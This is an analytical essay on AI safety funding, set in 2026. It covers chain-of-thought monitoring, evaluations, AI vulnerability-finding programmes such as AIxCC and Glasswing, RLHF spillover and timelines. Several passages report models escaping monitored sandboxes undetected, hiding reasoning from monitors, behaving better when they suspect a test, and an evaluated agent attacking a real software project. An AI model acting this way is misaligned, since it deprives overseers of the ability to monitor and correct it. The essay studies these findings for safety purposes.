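### A safeguard that is wearing out

Many frontier models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a second AI can read this *chain of thought* for signs of trouble. Companies taught models to reason in writing mainly to make them better at hard problems, so this safeguard arrived without a safety programme, though it may not last.

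In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that frontier models were bad at controlling what they wrote in their chains of thought, which made it harder for them to hide anything. Eight months later, OpenAI researchers were less optimistic in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). They found that models that predict text better can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and that further training can make models better at controlling what they write. They expect monitoring chains of thought to become harder as models grow more intelligent.

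AISI found the same trend in its tests of unreleased models. Some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues anticipated, according to their report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), which AISI summarises in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the tests had managed problems that would take the student six minutes.

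AISI also told models to escape from simulated *sandboxes*, closed environments that limit what a program can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

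Chain-of-thought monitoring arrived in the right order, before the most capable agents, but it is becoming less suited to the hazard as the hazard changes. A funder who compares only arrival dates would miss this. Lindsey proposes monitoring a model's activations directly. If written reasoning keeps getting less informative, interpretability will have to be ready sooner.

### Tests that models outgrow or recognise

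Evaluations can go out of date just as quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar, game-like puzzles in which a player must work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, its paper *ARC-AGI-3* reported that people could solve every puzzle and frontier models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). With a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, it scored 100%.

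Anyone who designs a test of whether a model is dangerous faces two difficulties that also arise with these puzzles, though the puzzles themselves don't measure danger. First, the best model can nearly pass a test that every model failed eight months earlier, and a funder can take almost that long to get from announcing a programme to awarding its grants. Second, the score depends on how hard the evaluator tries to help the model. An evaluator who used only the standard setup would have underestimated what GPT-6.2 Astra could do by almost 30 percentage points.

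Models can also recognise a test and behave differently because of it. In July 2026, an agent in one of AISI's cyber evaluations attacked a real software project. AISI replayed the scenario and reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that newer Claude models attacked less often but remarked more often that they were being tested. The newer models may have become safer, or they may have behaved well because they suspected a test, and observing their behaviour isn't enough to tell which.

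Interpretability research can make evaluations more trustworthy, which is an argument for funding both. When Anthropic researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, they suppressed the internal activity linked to recognising a test, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often. This suggests that ordinary tests had overstated its safety.

Evaluators also need secure facilities for testing. AISI had given its agents internet access so they would have the same tools as a real attacker. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that after the attack, the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. It resumed most evaluation work around the start of October. More money for new tests would not have helped much during the pause, but earlier spending on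 secure facilities might have prevented it.

### What did outside money add?

It is too early to measure what the Alignment Project has achieved. Its first grants are at most about a year old, and a fair test would need to compare applicants who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed it, as economists did for medical grants. AISI could prepare for that test now by keeping the scores of rejected applicants and following their work.

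Some of the outside money comes from AI companies themselves. OpenAI contributed about a fifth of the Alignment Project's total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon also support it. The project's accounts don't show whether this is new money for safety or displaces the companies' own research.

Company employees or fellows produced most of the interpretability results of late 2026. Outsiders' contributions to evaluation are easier to see. AISI compared models from rival companies on the same tests, which no company is well placed to do. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, supplied some of the evidence that persuaded Dalrymple to stop ARIA's £18 million competition. Outsiders also checked Goodfire's claims on 22 models that its paper had not covered. Companies do publish unwelcome findings about their own models, as OpenAI did on monitoring, but they choose what to study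 and when to report it.

Funding alone doesn't let academics look inside unreleased frontier models, where detectors most need to work, because they also need the company's permission. They can study models that anyone can download, as Goodfire and Anthropic's fellows did, and Amodei points out that much of this research needs little computing power.

A funder could still pay for the test that would settle whether detection has arrived. The test would need about 60 models with different planted goals, which would be kept secret from the people who build the detectors. Each new generation of models would need a new set. A company that wants to show its own detector works has less reason to pay for a test that the detector might fail.

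## Can funding bring AI security tools forward?

An AI system that finds flaws in software can help people repair them or exploit them. Funders of security tools want defenders to find and repair flaws before attackers can use AI to exploit them on a large scale. Since 2025, AI systems have found flaws faster than almost anyone expected, and repairs have not kept up.

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes the best-known argument for this kind of funding. He calls it d/acc, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". In *d/acc* (2025), he argues that people should speed up technology in general, but especially the kinds that help them defend themselves. This is close to differential technology development, but it adds the condition that protection should not depend on a central authority.

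Software security is a hard case for d/acc because attackers and defenders use the same tools. Defenders have one lasting advantage, which is that attackers can't use a flaw once everyone has repaired it. But a published repair also reveals the flaw to attackers, who can use it against anyone who hasn't installed the repair.

Another objection is that d/acc doesn't settle who will pay. Much software relies on free components that volunteers maintain, and the companies that use them have little reason to pay for everyone's security. Approval from like-minded people may motivate some developers for a while, but it is a weak substitute for a salary.

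### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a similar agency for health. Teams had to build systems that could find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. Woeste's *Hack to the Future* puts the total prize fund at $30.5 million. Forty-two teams entered the semifinal in August 2024, and the best seven won $2 million each (DARPA, 2024). A year later the top three finalists won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.

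According to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the seven systems in the final ran for about 143 hours on 53 tasks based on real programs, such as the network tool Wireshark. The tasks included 63 known flaws, most of which the organisers wrote by hand so that AI models could not have seen them in training. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credits for AI models.

A system earned up to two points for proving a flaw existed by producing an input that made the program fail. It earned up to six for a patch that stopped the failure and kept the program working. Late submissions earned less, and inaccurate teams lost points. Theori, which came third, would have come second without its penalty.

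Together the teams found 54 of the 63 flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal they had found 37% and patched 25%. Some of that improvement may have come from better AI models, and some from a change to the semifinal rule that teams could score for patching only flaws they had proved themselves.

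DARPA gives the average cost as about $152 per successful submission, but the seven teams often submitted proofs and patches for the same flaw. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending on computing and models at $359,000, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 patched flaws. The $8,300 figure overstates the cost of running one system, but neither figure includes the prizes or two years of development.

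The patches also needed checking, because even the top two teams got 16% and 21% of theirs wrong. A bad patch can stop a program from crashing without removing the cause, or quietly change what the program does.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first announced 18, Zhang and colleagues count 25, and Woeste reports that outside engineers reproduced 27. Some of these were not security problems under the projects' own rules, and the developers had already fixed others.

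### From competition to working tools

All seven teams released their systems for anyone to use, but more than six months after the final, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, found them "largely unusable outside their original teams". The systems depended on the competition's cloud setup, which had since shut down, and the winning system needed more than 20 virtual machines. Chin and colleagues adapted the winner to run without that setup, and it found 10 new bugs in eight projects.

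DARPA and ARPA-H had set aside another $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important software, with at most $10,000 per project. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux. Like the driverless-car races, the competition produced an impressive demonstration that still needed a lot of engineering. But real use followed much sooner this time, partly because the sponsors kept paying for it.

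### Would general AI models have done it anyway?

The finalists built their systems around AI models that anyone could rent. About 94% of their spending on models went to Anthropic and OpenAI. Much of what the systems could do therefore came from research that DARPA had not funded.

Zhang and colleagues tried to measure what the teams had added. They first ran *fuzzing*, an older technique that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it fail, and it exposed 34 of the 63 flaws without any language model. They then gave Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, the proof of each flaw, and it correctly patched 33. This was easier than the competition because the agent did not have to find the flaws. The teams' systems also patched 16 flaws that neither Claude Code nor another simple agent could patch. Even so, Zhang and colleagues think that a system using only these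 basic methods would have finished in the top three if it had run reliably. Several teams lost most of their points because their systems broke down.

General-purpose models soon caught up at finding flaws. On CyberGym, a test of this skill, the best score rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). In March 2026, seven months after the final, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that one such model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Firefox's maker, Mozilla, rated 14 of them high severity.

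The competition therefore probably brought AI flaw-finding forward by months at most. It may have brought AI repair forward by more, because the teams worked out how to test a patch automatically before submitting it. Both estimates are uncertain. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave the teams credits and technical support, and may have learned from the teams that security was worth pursuing.

### Glasswing

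In April 2026, Anthropic took a different approach with its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it judged too dangerous to release publicly. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could look for vulnerabilities in their own software before attackers could. This is an unusually direct attempt to put defence ahead of attack, but it is far from decentralised, since Anthropic decides who can take part.

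Davison's *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (2026) reports that about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by June. Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects. 量子位's *Claude狂挖3.8万个漏洞，竟然管挖不管埋？* (2026) reports that the company had promised $100 million in model credits and $4 million in donations for open-source security. The credits are worth 25 times as much as the donations, which go to the people who maintain the code.

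By November Anthropic had reported thousands of flaws, but few were confirmed as fixed. The security company VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, the people who look after each project (Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Anthropic (2026) gives a higher figure of 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 reported, which is still only 12%. The higher figure includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report (Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*), so it is the better guide to repairs. Neither figure includes the repairs that partners such as Microsoft made to their own products.

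The low share of flaws patched is partly to be expected because many of the reports are recent. The share has also risen since May, when Coopersmith (2026) recorded 97 patches for 1,596 reports, or 6%, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. But patching is still slow. The number of patched flaws rose from 421 in early September to 629 in early November, or about 26 a week. At that rate, maintainers would need more than three years to patch the other 4,458, even if Anthropic reported no new ones.

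Glasswing accounts for only a small part of the year's surge in recorded flaws. The main public register gained 93,450 entries in 2026 by early November, 442 of them from Anthropic, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Epoch AI thinks easier discovery almost certainly explains some of the increase. The flaws existed before anyone recorded them, so the surge doesn't mean that software has become less safe. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of Anthropic's 442. This may be because the early warnings worked or because most of the flaws were of little use to an attacker.

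### Why the repairs are slow

Somebody has to check that each reported flaw is real. Outside security firms had reviewed about 17% of Anthropic's 37,966 candidate flaws by November and judged 94% of those valid. Maintainers often judge the reports less favorably, partly because Anthropic counts a flaw as valid even if someone has already reported it or the maintainer doesn't intend to fix it. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, assessed 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 did not describe security flaws and six described minor ones. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%.

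Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*. In October, Anthropic offered to send unchecked reports straight to maintainers who wanted them. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the service is for projects that can already keep up, which leaves out those that most need help.

Smaller efforts have had a larger share of their findings fixed.

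| Effort | Flaws | Patched | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Glasswing's open-source reports | 5,087 reported | 629 | 12% |
| Team Atlanta, since the DARPA final | 25 found | 9 | 36% |
| FuzzingBrain, since the DARPA final | 62 found | 36 | 58% |
| KIberschutz, a small German service | 120 reported | about 96 | 80% |

Cornelißen, who runs KIberschutz, attributes its record to checking every flaw and sending maintainers a demonstration they can repeat. The comparison is rough because the efforts examined different projects and some maintainers had more time to respond, but it suggests that a few well-prepared reports help a maintainer more than a large number of less carefully prepared ones.

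Organisations with paid engineers have also fixed far more. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found in a single version of Firefox, according to devtake. Anthropic reported in May that a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual.

Then users have to install the patch. Moody's found in October 2026 that flaws attackers are already exploiting typically take three months to patch. The effect on timing is easiest to see with a simplified case. Suppose attackers and defenders find a flaw on the same day, the maintainer needs 14 days to fix it and users need 90 days to install the fix. Users are then exposed for 104 days. If AI lets both sides find the flaw two months sooner, the exposed period starts two months sooner and still lasts 104 days. With a head start for defenders, it becomes

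exposed period = days to fix + days to install − head start

so a head start of 60 days cuts it to 44. Halving the installation time would cut it by 45 days even without a head start.

Defenders keep their head start only while attackers have no equally good model. If thieves copied the weights of a model like Mythos, they could end it immediately. Funding can improve the security of weights fairly directly, because a company controls its own computers and doesn't need thousands of volunteers to cooperate. But Anthropic expects many companies to develop equally capable models soon, so even perfect protection of one model would probably preserve the head start for only a limited time.

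### Rewriting the software instead

A more ambitious plan is to remove whole classes of flaw at once. Programs in the languages C and C++ can accidentally read or overwrite computer memory they should not touch. *The Great Refactor*, Bradley and Sastry's proposal for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, attributes an estimated 70% of the flaws in C and C++ code to such errors. The language Rust prevents most of them because its compiler, which turns code into a working program, rejects code that might cause them. Bradley and Sastry want a dedicated organisation to use AI to translate 100 million lines of important open-source code into Rust before 2030.

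According to daily.dev, the project was still looking for $100 million, which works out at $1 a line. The AI costs far less. Momeu (2026), in *I Spent $174 Transpiling 12 Open-Source C Projects (28K Lines) to Rust*, paid about 0.6 cents a line, and at that price 100 million lines would cost roughly $620,000. Large, tangled programs will cost more per line, but most of the budget would probably go to paying people to test and maintain the new code.

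AI tools can reliably translate programs of up to about 5,000 lines under supervision, but many important libraries are far longer. DARPA's TRACTOR programme funds work on translating C to Rust. One of its projects, Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR*, uses language models because no conventional tool can translate all C code into safe Rust. Much larger rewrites are already possible when the owner wants one. In May 2026, the developers of Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, merged a million lines of AI-written Rust, according to a news report quoted in cracauer@'s *AI and Rust triggers*. But they were translating from Zig, a newer language than C, and they did not have to persuade any volunteers because Anthropic owns Bun.

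Rust does not prevent other mistakes, such as letting the wrong person log in. Formal verification, the approach behind ARIA's programme, can rule out more of them, but it used to take an enormous amount of work. The proof for seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of C, took roughly 20 person-years in the 2000s. At that rate, 100 million lines would take about 230,000 person-years. AI should greatly reduce the work of writing proofs, but people still have to decide what each program is supposed to do, and for old software nobody may have written that down.

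### Which steps can money shorten?

More money for finding flaws would probably achieve little now. AI companies are already paying for it, and different searchers increasingly find the same flaws. Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 to 1,670 between September and November.

Checking and repair are much better uses of money. If an experienced engineer costs $200,000 a year and can handle two reports a week, clearing the 4,458 unpatched reports would cost about $9 million, less than a tenth of what Anthropic promised in model credits. The real cost could easily be several times higher, since some repairs take weeks and good engineers who know the code are scarce. Paying existing maintainers is the obvious place to start, though some have other jobs and may not want to turn a hobby into full-time work.

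Outsiders can write a patch or translate a library, but they can't make a project accept it. A maintainer who takes on a million lines of unfamiliar Rust has to look after them for years, and people who know Rust well are in short supply. A funder who wants rewritten code in use by 2030 should therefore get maintainers' agreement before paying for the translation.

Installing security updates is the hardest step to speed up with funding. Browser makers can update most users' browsers automatically within days, but a hospital may be unable to switch off a machine for an update, and some manufacturers no longer issue updates for devices that people still use. Funding can pay for replacements and safer ways to update, but the people who run those systems decide when to use them.

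## Would AI safety funding gain on AI capabilities?

More money for AI safety would probably shorten the time people spend with a dangerous AI capability and no safeguard. It is much less likely to make the safeguard arrive first, because the capability may arrive before new research projects finish. Funding narrows the gap by *a* − *b*, where *a* is the number of years it brings the safeguard forward and *b* is the number of years that spillover brings the capability forward. AI researchers have argued mostly about *b*.

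### The dispute over human feedback

The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers from a language model, and a second model learns to score answers in a way that predicts their choices. In the usual version, if answer A scores *d* points more than answer B,

chance that people prefer A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*d*))

so a lead of one point means that people should prefer A about 73% of the time. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

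Paul Christiano worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017, hoping that it would lead to ways of controlling systems more capable than people. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF, and other companies rushed to compete. Some safety researchers concluded that Christiano's work had advanced AI capabilities more than AI safety.

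Christiano argues in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that researchers had to build RLHF, a simple method, before they could study how it fails, and that many more ambitious proposals use the same parts. He also thinks the spillover was tiny, because other people would have developed RLHF soon anyway and companies could have got nearly the same result by training models on examples of good conversations. He "wildly" guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020 and brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

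Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and OpenAI's earlier model GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. The two disagreed less after Habryka explained that he was comparing the $10 billion with total AI investment of $200–500 billion a year, since Christiano could accept an increase of 2–5%. Christiano guessed that cancelling ChatGPT's release would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks, while Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks and gave RLHF at least half the credit.

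They still disagreed about whether training on example conversations would have worked nearly as well as RLHF. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened users in early 2023. He thought Microsoft had probably trained it without RLHF, and concluded that RLHF must have mattered commercially. This would be good evidence if Microsoft did train the chatbot that way, but that was a guess.

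The argument against his work that Christiano found most compelling is about *a* instead. He had hoped that RLHF would soon lead to more advanced safety methods, but these seemed to start working only on models about 100 times larger than he had expected. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on methods better suited to small models.

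Even Habryka's upper estimate is only about four months, and it concerns the most successful AI product of its time. Most safety projects surely affect capabilities far less. But if a few projects cause nearly all the spillover, a funder can learn little from an average project about the risk of backing the next RLHF.

### Separating safety from general progress

A different problem is that some supposed safety research may just measure how capable a model is. Ren and colleagues tested this in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined chat models' results on ordinary ability tests into a single score, which explained around 70% of the differences between models on those tests. They then compared this score with the models' results on safety tests. Many of the safety results followed it closely, including those for truthfulness and knowledge of ethics. Results on tests of social bias followed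 it much less closely. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models scored as more dangerous.

A correlation of 0.9 would mean that general ability accounts for 81% of the variation in safety scores. Funding to raise those scores would mostly buy improvements that ordinary progress was about to provide, so *a* would be close to zero. The correlation doesn't show that safety research speeds up capabilities. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation doesn't show that a test is good.

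Later work suggests that developers can improve at least some safety scores separately from general ability. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents design training methods to reduce ten measurable faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods reduced the faults significantly and left general ability largely unchanged. This is better evidence of separate progress than a correlation across models, though it covers only faults that a public test can detect.

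Interpretability can also help people design more capable models. In 2022 Anthropic researchers described *induction heads*, parts of a model that find an earlier use of the current word and copy what came after it. Later that year Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues used a test based on induction heads to design H3, an alternative to the mechanism that most language models use to connect distant words that needs less computation. Dao also helped to design its successor, Mamba, and companies including IBM and Nvidia have since put Mamba layers in some of their models. But Fu and Dao's team also used an older memory test unrelated to safety, so they might have found the design without the research on induction heads.

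Capability researchers also look inside models for their own reasons. Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues, who wanted language models to handle longer texts, found in 2023 that the models direct a lot of unneeded attention to the first word. The discovery didn't require safety funding. In 2025 OpenAI gave its openly available models a built-in outlet for this attention. Changes to a model's design can also help people understand it, as they did with Cammarata's image model.

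### How small is the safety field?

Safety funding has grown very quickly from a low base.

| Year | Money for AI safety | How people counted it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | About $40 million | Spending by the effective altruism movement, from one large funder's grant records |
| 2020 | $10–50 million | Toby Ord's estimate of spending to reduce AI risk |
| 2025 | About $550 million | Sum of figures for individual funders |
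| 2026 | About $1.8 billion expected | Sum of forecasts for individual funders |

The two older figures come from *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. The recent totals are rough sums of the entries in *AI safety funder bulletin*, a directory of 11 funders. Some money is counted twice because funders give to each other. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, accounts for $400 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total, and its 2025 figure includes only grants it has made public. The forecast for another funder, Longview Philanthropy, doubles its total for the first half of the year.

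Besides technical research, the totals also cover policy work, training courses and, in some cases, biosecurity. They leave out what AI companies and most governments spend on safety, which could be a large part of the real total.

AI companies spend far more on capabilities. OpenAI alone reportedly spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, about twelve times what all these funders gave in the whole year. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent roughly $400 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2025, and in early 2026 they planned to spend about $650 billion that year. Much of that spending is for serving existing customers, so OpenAI's research budget is the fairer comparison.

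Stephen McAleese added up the staff of known organisations and counted about 1,100 people working full-time on AI safety in 2025, about 600 of whom did technical work. Looser estimates are as high as a few thousand. OpenAI alone has several thousand employees, though many do not do research.

Safety research is much smaller than capability research, which limits how much it can speed up capabilities. If safety researchers did 2% of all AI research, and an hour of their work helped capabilities a quarter as much as an hour of capability research, capabilities would advance about 0.5% faster. A hazard three years away would then arrive five or six days sooner. This is close to Christiano's guess about his own work.

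A small field can also grow a lot for a modest sum, as neglected medical subjects did during the Second World War. But tripling the money in a year won't triple the research, because the field has to train or recruit more researchers, and getting scientists to move far from their usual topics is expensive. Much of the extra money may go to higher salaries, computing power and less promising projects.

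### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

A hazard could also arrive sooner without any spillover from safety work, because companies use their models to build better ones. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current speed-up to AI.

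The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The public also can't check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company's private estimate was just below two.

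By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of Google DeepMind's own research, although AI was automating parts of the work. A month later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's contribution to building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

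Kavukcuoglu's statement and the report could both be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI could do a lot of the work and still only keep progress from slowing. The two companies may also differ in how well they use AI or how they measure progress. The finding about Anthropic is more credible because an outside group studied the company's data, but it applies to only one company.

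Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows why a doubling would mean a much larger change in the work of researchers. Capabilities improve partly through better methods and partly through more computing power. If each normally contributes half of the progress and computing power keeps growing at the usual rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model,

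speed of finding better methods = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

so finding them three times as fast takes nine times the labour. Cotra settles on about ten times, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's employees informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits, but people are often poor judges of how much time a tool saves them.

### How long is left?

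Three months before METR's assessment, forecasters at the AI Futures Project said their timelines had barely changed (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). After the assessment, they shortened their timelines sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), they all expect an AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

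They used several methods:

| Method | Date for AI that replaces the best AI researchers |
| --- | --- |
| Their full model, adjusted to fit a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI | February 2027 |
| Continuing the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Continuing the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Continuing the trend in how much faster employees say they work | Mid-2028 |

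The methods agree fairly well, but most of them rely on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The group behind the *AI 2027* scenario has also overestimated progress and then underestimated it within two years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace the scenario had predicted, or 75% on a later count. The group's model then gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one the group now infers from METR's findings. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) records a wide range of other reactions. Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, and many people remain sceptical.

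If the forecasts for 2027 are right, most kinds of research funding are too slow to produce a safeguard first. The Manhattan Project took almost three years after the government fully committed to it, and DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge took two years to reach its final. The British government's Alignment Project took about seven months from its launch to its first awards. Anthropic's automated search for jailbreaks took about eight months, but the company already had the staff, models and computers it needed. A funder with a year can pay people to finish work that is nearly ready or to use existing tools, but the British fund could hardly have launched a new field in that time.

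### Could AI work on safety first?

Faster AI research need not favour capabilities over safety, because AI can do safety research too. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes this case in *AI for AI safety*. He describes one loop in which AI helps researchers build more capable AI, and another in which it helps people make AI safe. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he warns that if only the first loop speeds up, human safety researchers will have to keep pace with huge numbers of very fast AI systems doing capabilities research.

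But giving the same tools to both groups doesn't change the order. Suppose that, at today's pace, a hazard is two years away and its safeguard is four. If AI makes both kinds of research four times as fast, the hazard arrives in six months and the safeguard in a year. The exposed period falls from two years to six months, although capability researchers get through two years' worth of progress in those six months. For the safeguard to come first, AI would have to speed up safety research more than twice as much as capability research. In general, the condition is

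speed-up of safety research ÷ speed-up of capability research > *S* ÷ *H*

where *S* and *H* are the years until the safeguard and the hazard at today's pace.

The speed-up may well favour capabilities instead. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* reviews evidence that automated research will help capabilities, including dangerous ones, much more than it helps safety. An AI agent can try thousands of ways to raise a score on a programming test, but nobody has a reliable score for whether a model has a hidden goal. In a discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith accepted that capability research may be inherently easier to automate. He therefore wants limits on capabilities even if AI turns out to be good at safety research.

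Carlsmith has other worries about the plan. People may fail to get a model's best work on safety, or fail to recognise when that work is bad. A model that doesn't share their aims might do good research on everything except safety. By the time AI can do the research, it may also be able to escape human control. Chen and colleagues' results are encouraging on the first worry, but their agents had public tests to work towards, which the hardest safety problems lack.

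Funders can make it easier for AI to do safety research, though they can't order an AI company to use its best unreleased model for it. Writing for the research group Forethought in 2025, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that people can bring useful applications of AI forward by preparing training data, building software around existing models and reserving computing power for those applications. On this view, a large set of models with planted goals would be a good purchase, because AI systems could use some of them to develop better detectors while evaluators kept the rest hidden for testing.

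### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose a safeguard is five years away without new funding. A funder starts a large programme today, and the money takes a year to affect any research. After that, safety research goes faster by a fraction *s*, and spillover makes capability research go faster by a fraction *q*. Without the programme, the hazard would arrive in *H* years, where *H* is at least one. Then

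years until safeguard = 1 + 4 ÷ (1 + *s*)

years until hazard = 1 + (*H* − 1) ÷ (1 + *q*)

In the middle case, *s* is 50%, *q* is 1% and *H* is three years. The safeguard arrives in about 3.7 years and the hazard in just under three, so the exposed period falls from 24 months to about eight. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the other two at their middle values.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
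| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spillover (*q* = 0.1%, 1%, 5%) | 8 months exposed | 8 months exposed | 9 months exposed |
| Scale (*s* = 10%, 50%, 200%) | 20 months exposed | 8 months exposed | Safeguard leads by 8 months |
| Time (*H* = 1, 3, 4.5 years) | 32 months exposed | 8 months exposed | Safeguard leads by 10 months |

Whether the order can change depends on how soon the hazard arrives. If it is a year away, no budget can put the safeguard first, because the money takes that long to have any effect. But the programme still gains about 16 months in every case in that row. Without it, people would be exposed for 48 months instead of 32. A larger programme gains more, as the middle row shows, provided the money speeds up research.

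Spillover matters little unless it is far larger than 5% or the direct gain is small. Habryka's upper guess of 16 weeks would raise the middle case only from eight months to about 12. But if the programme speeds up safety research by just 10%, the gain is a little over four months, and 16 weeks of spillover would cancel most of it. Spillover is therefore a concern for funders mainly when a project's benefit to safety is doubtful.

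Combining funding with a slowdown would also reduce exposure more than either would alone. If the hazard is a year away, the middle-sized programme alone leaves 32 months of exposure, a two-year slowdown alone leaves 24, and the two together leave about eight. Export controls couldn't provide that slowdown, so the leading American companies would have to slow down themselves. The calculation assumes that safety research continues at the same pace during the slowdown. In his defence of RLHF, Christiano expected most effective safety work to happen on systems close to being dangerous, so a slowdown that comes too early might gain less.
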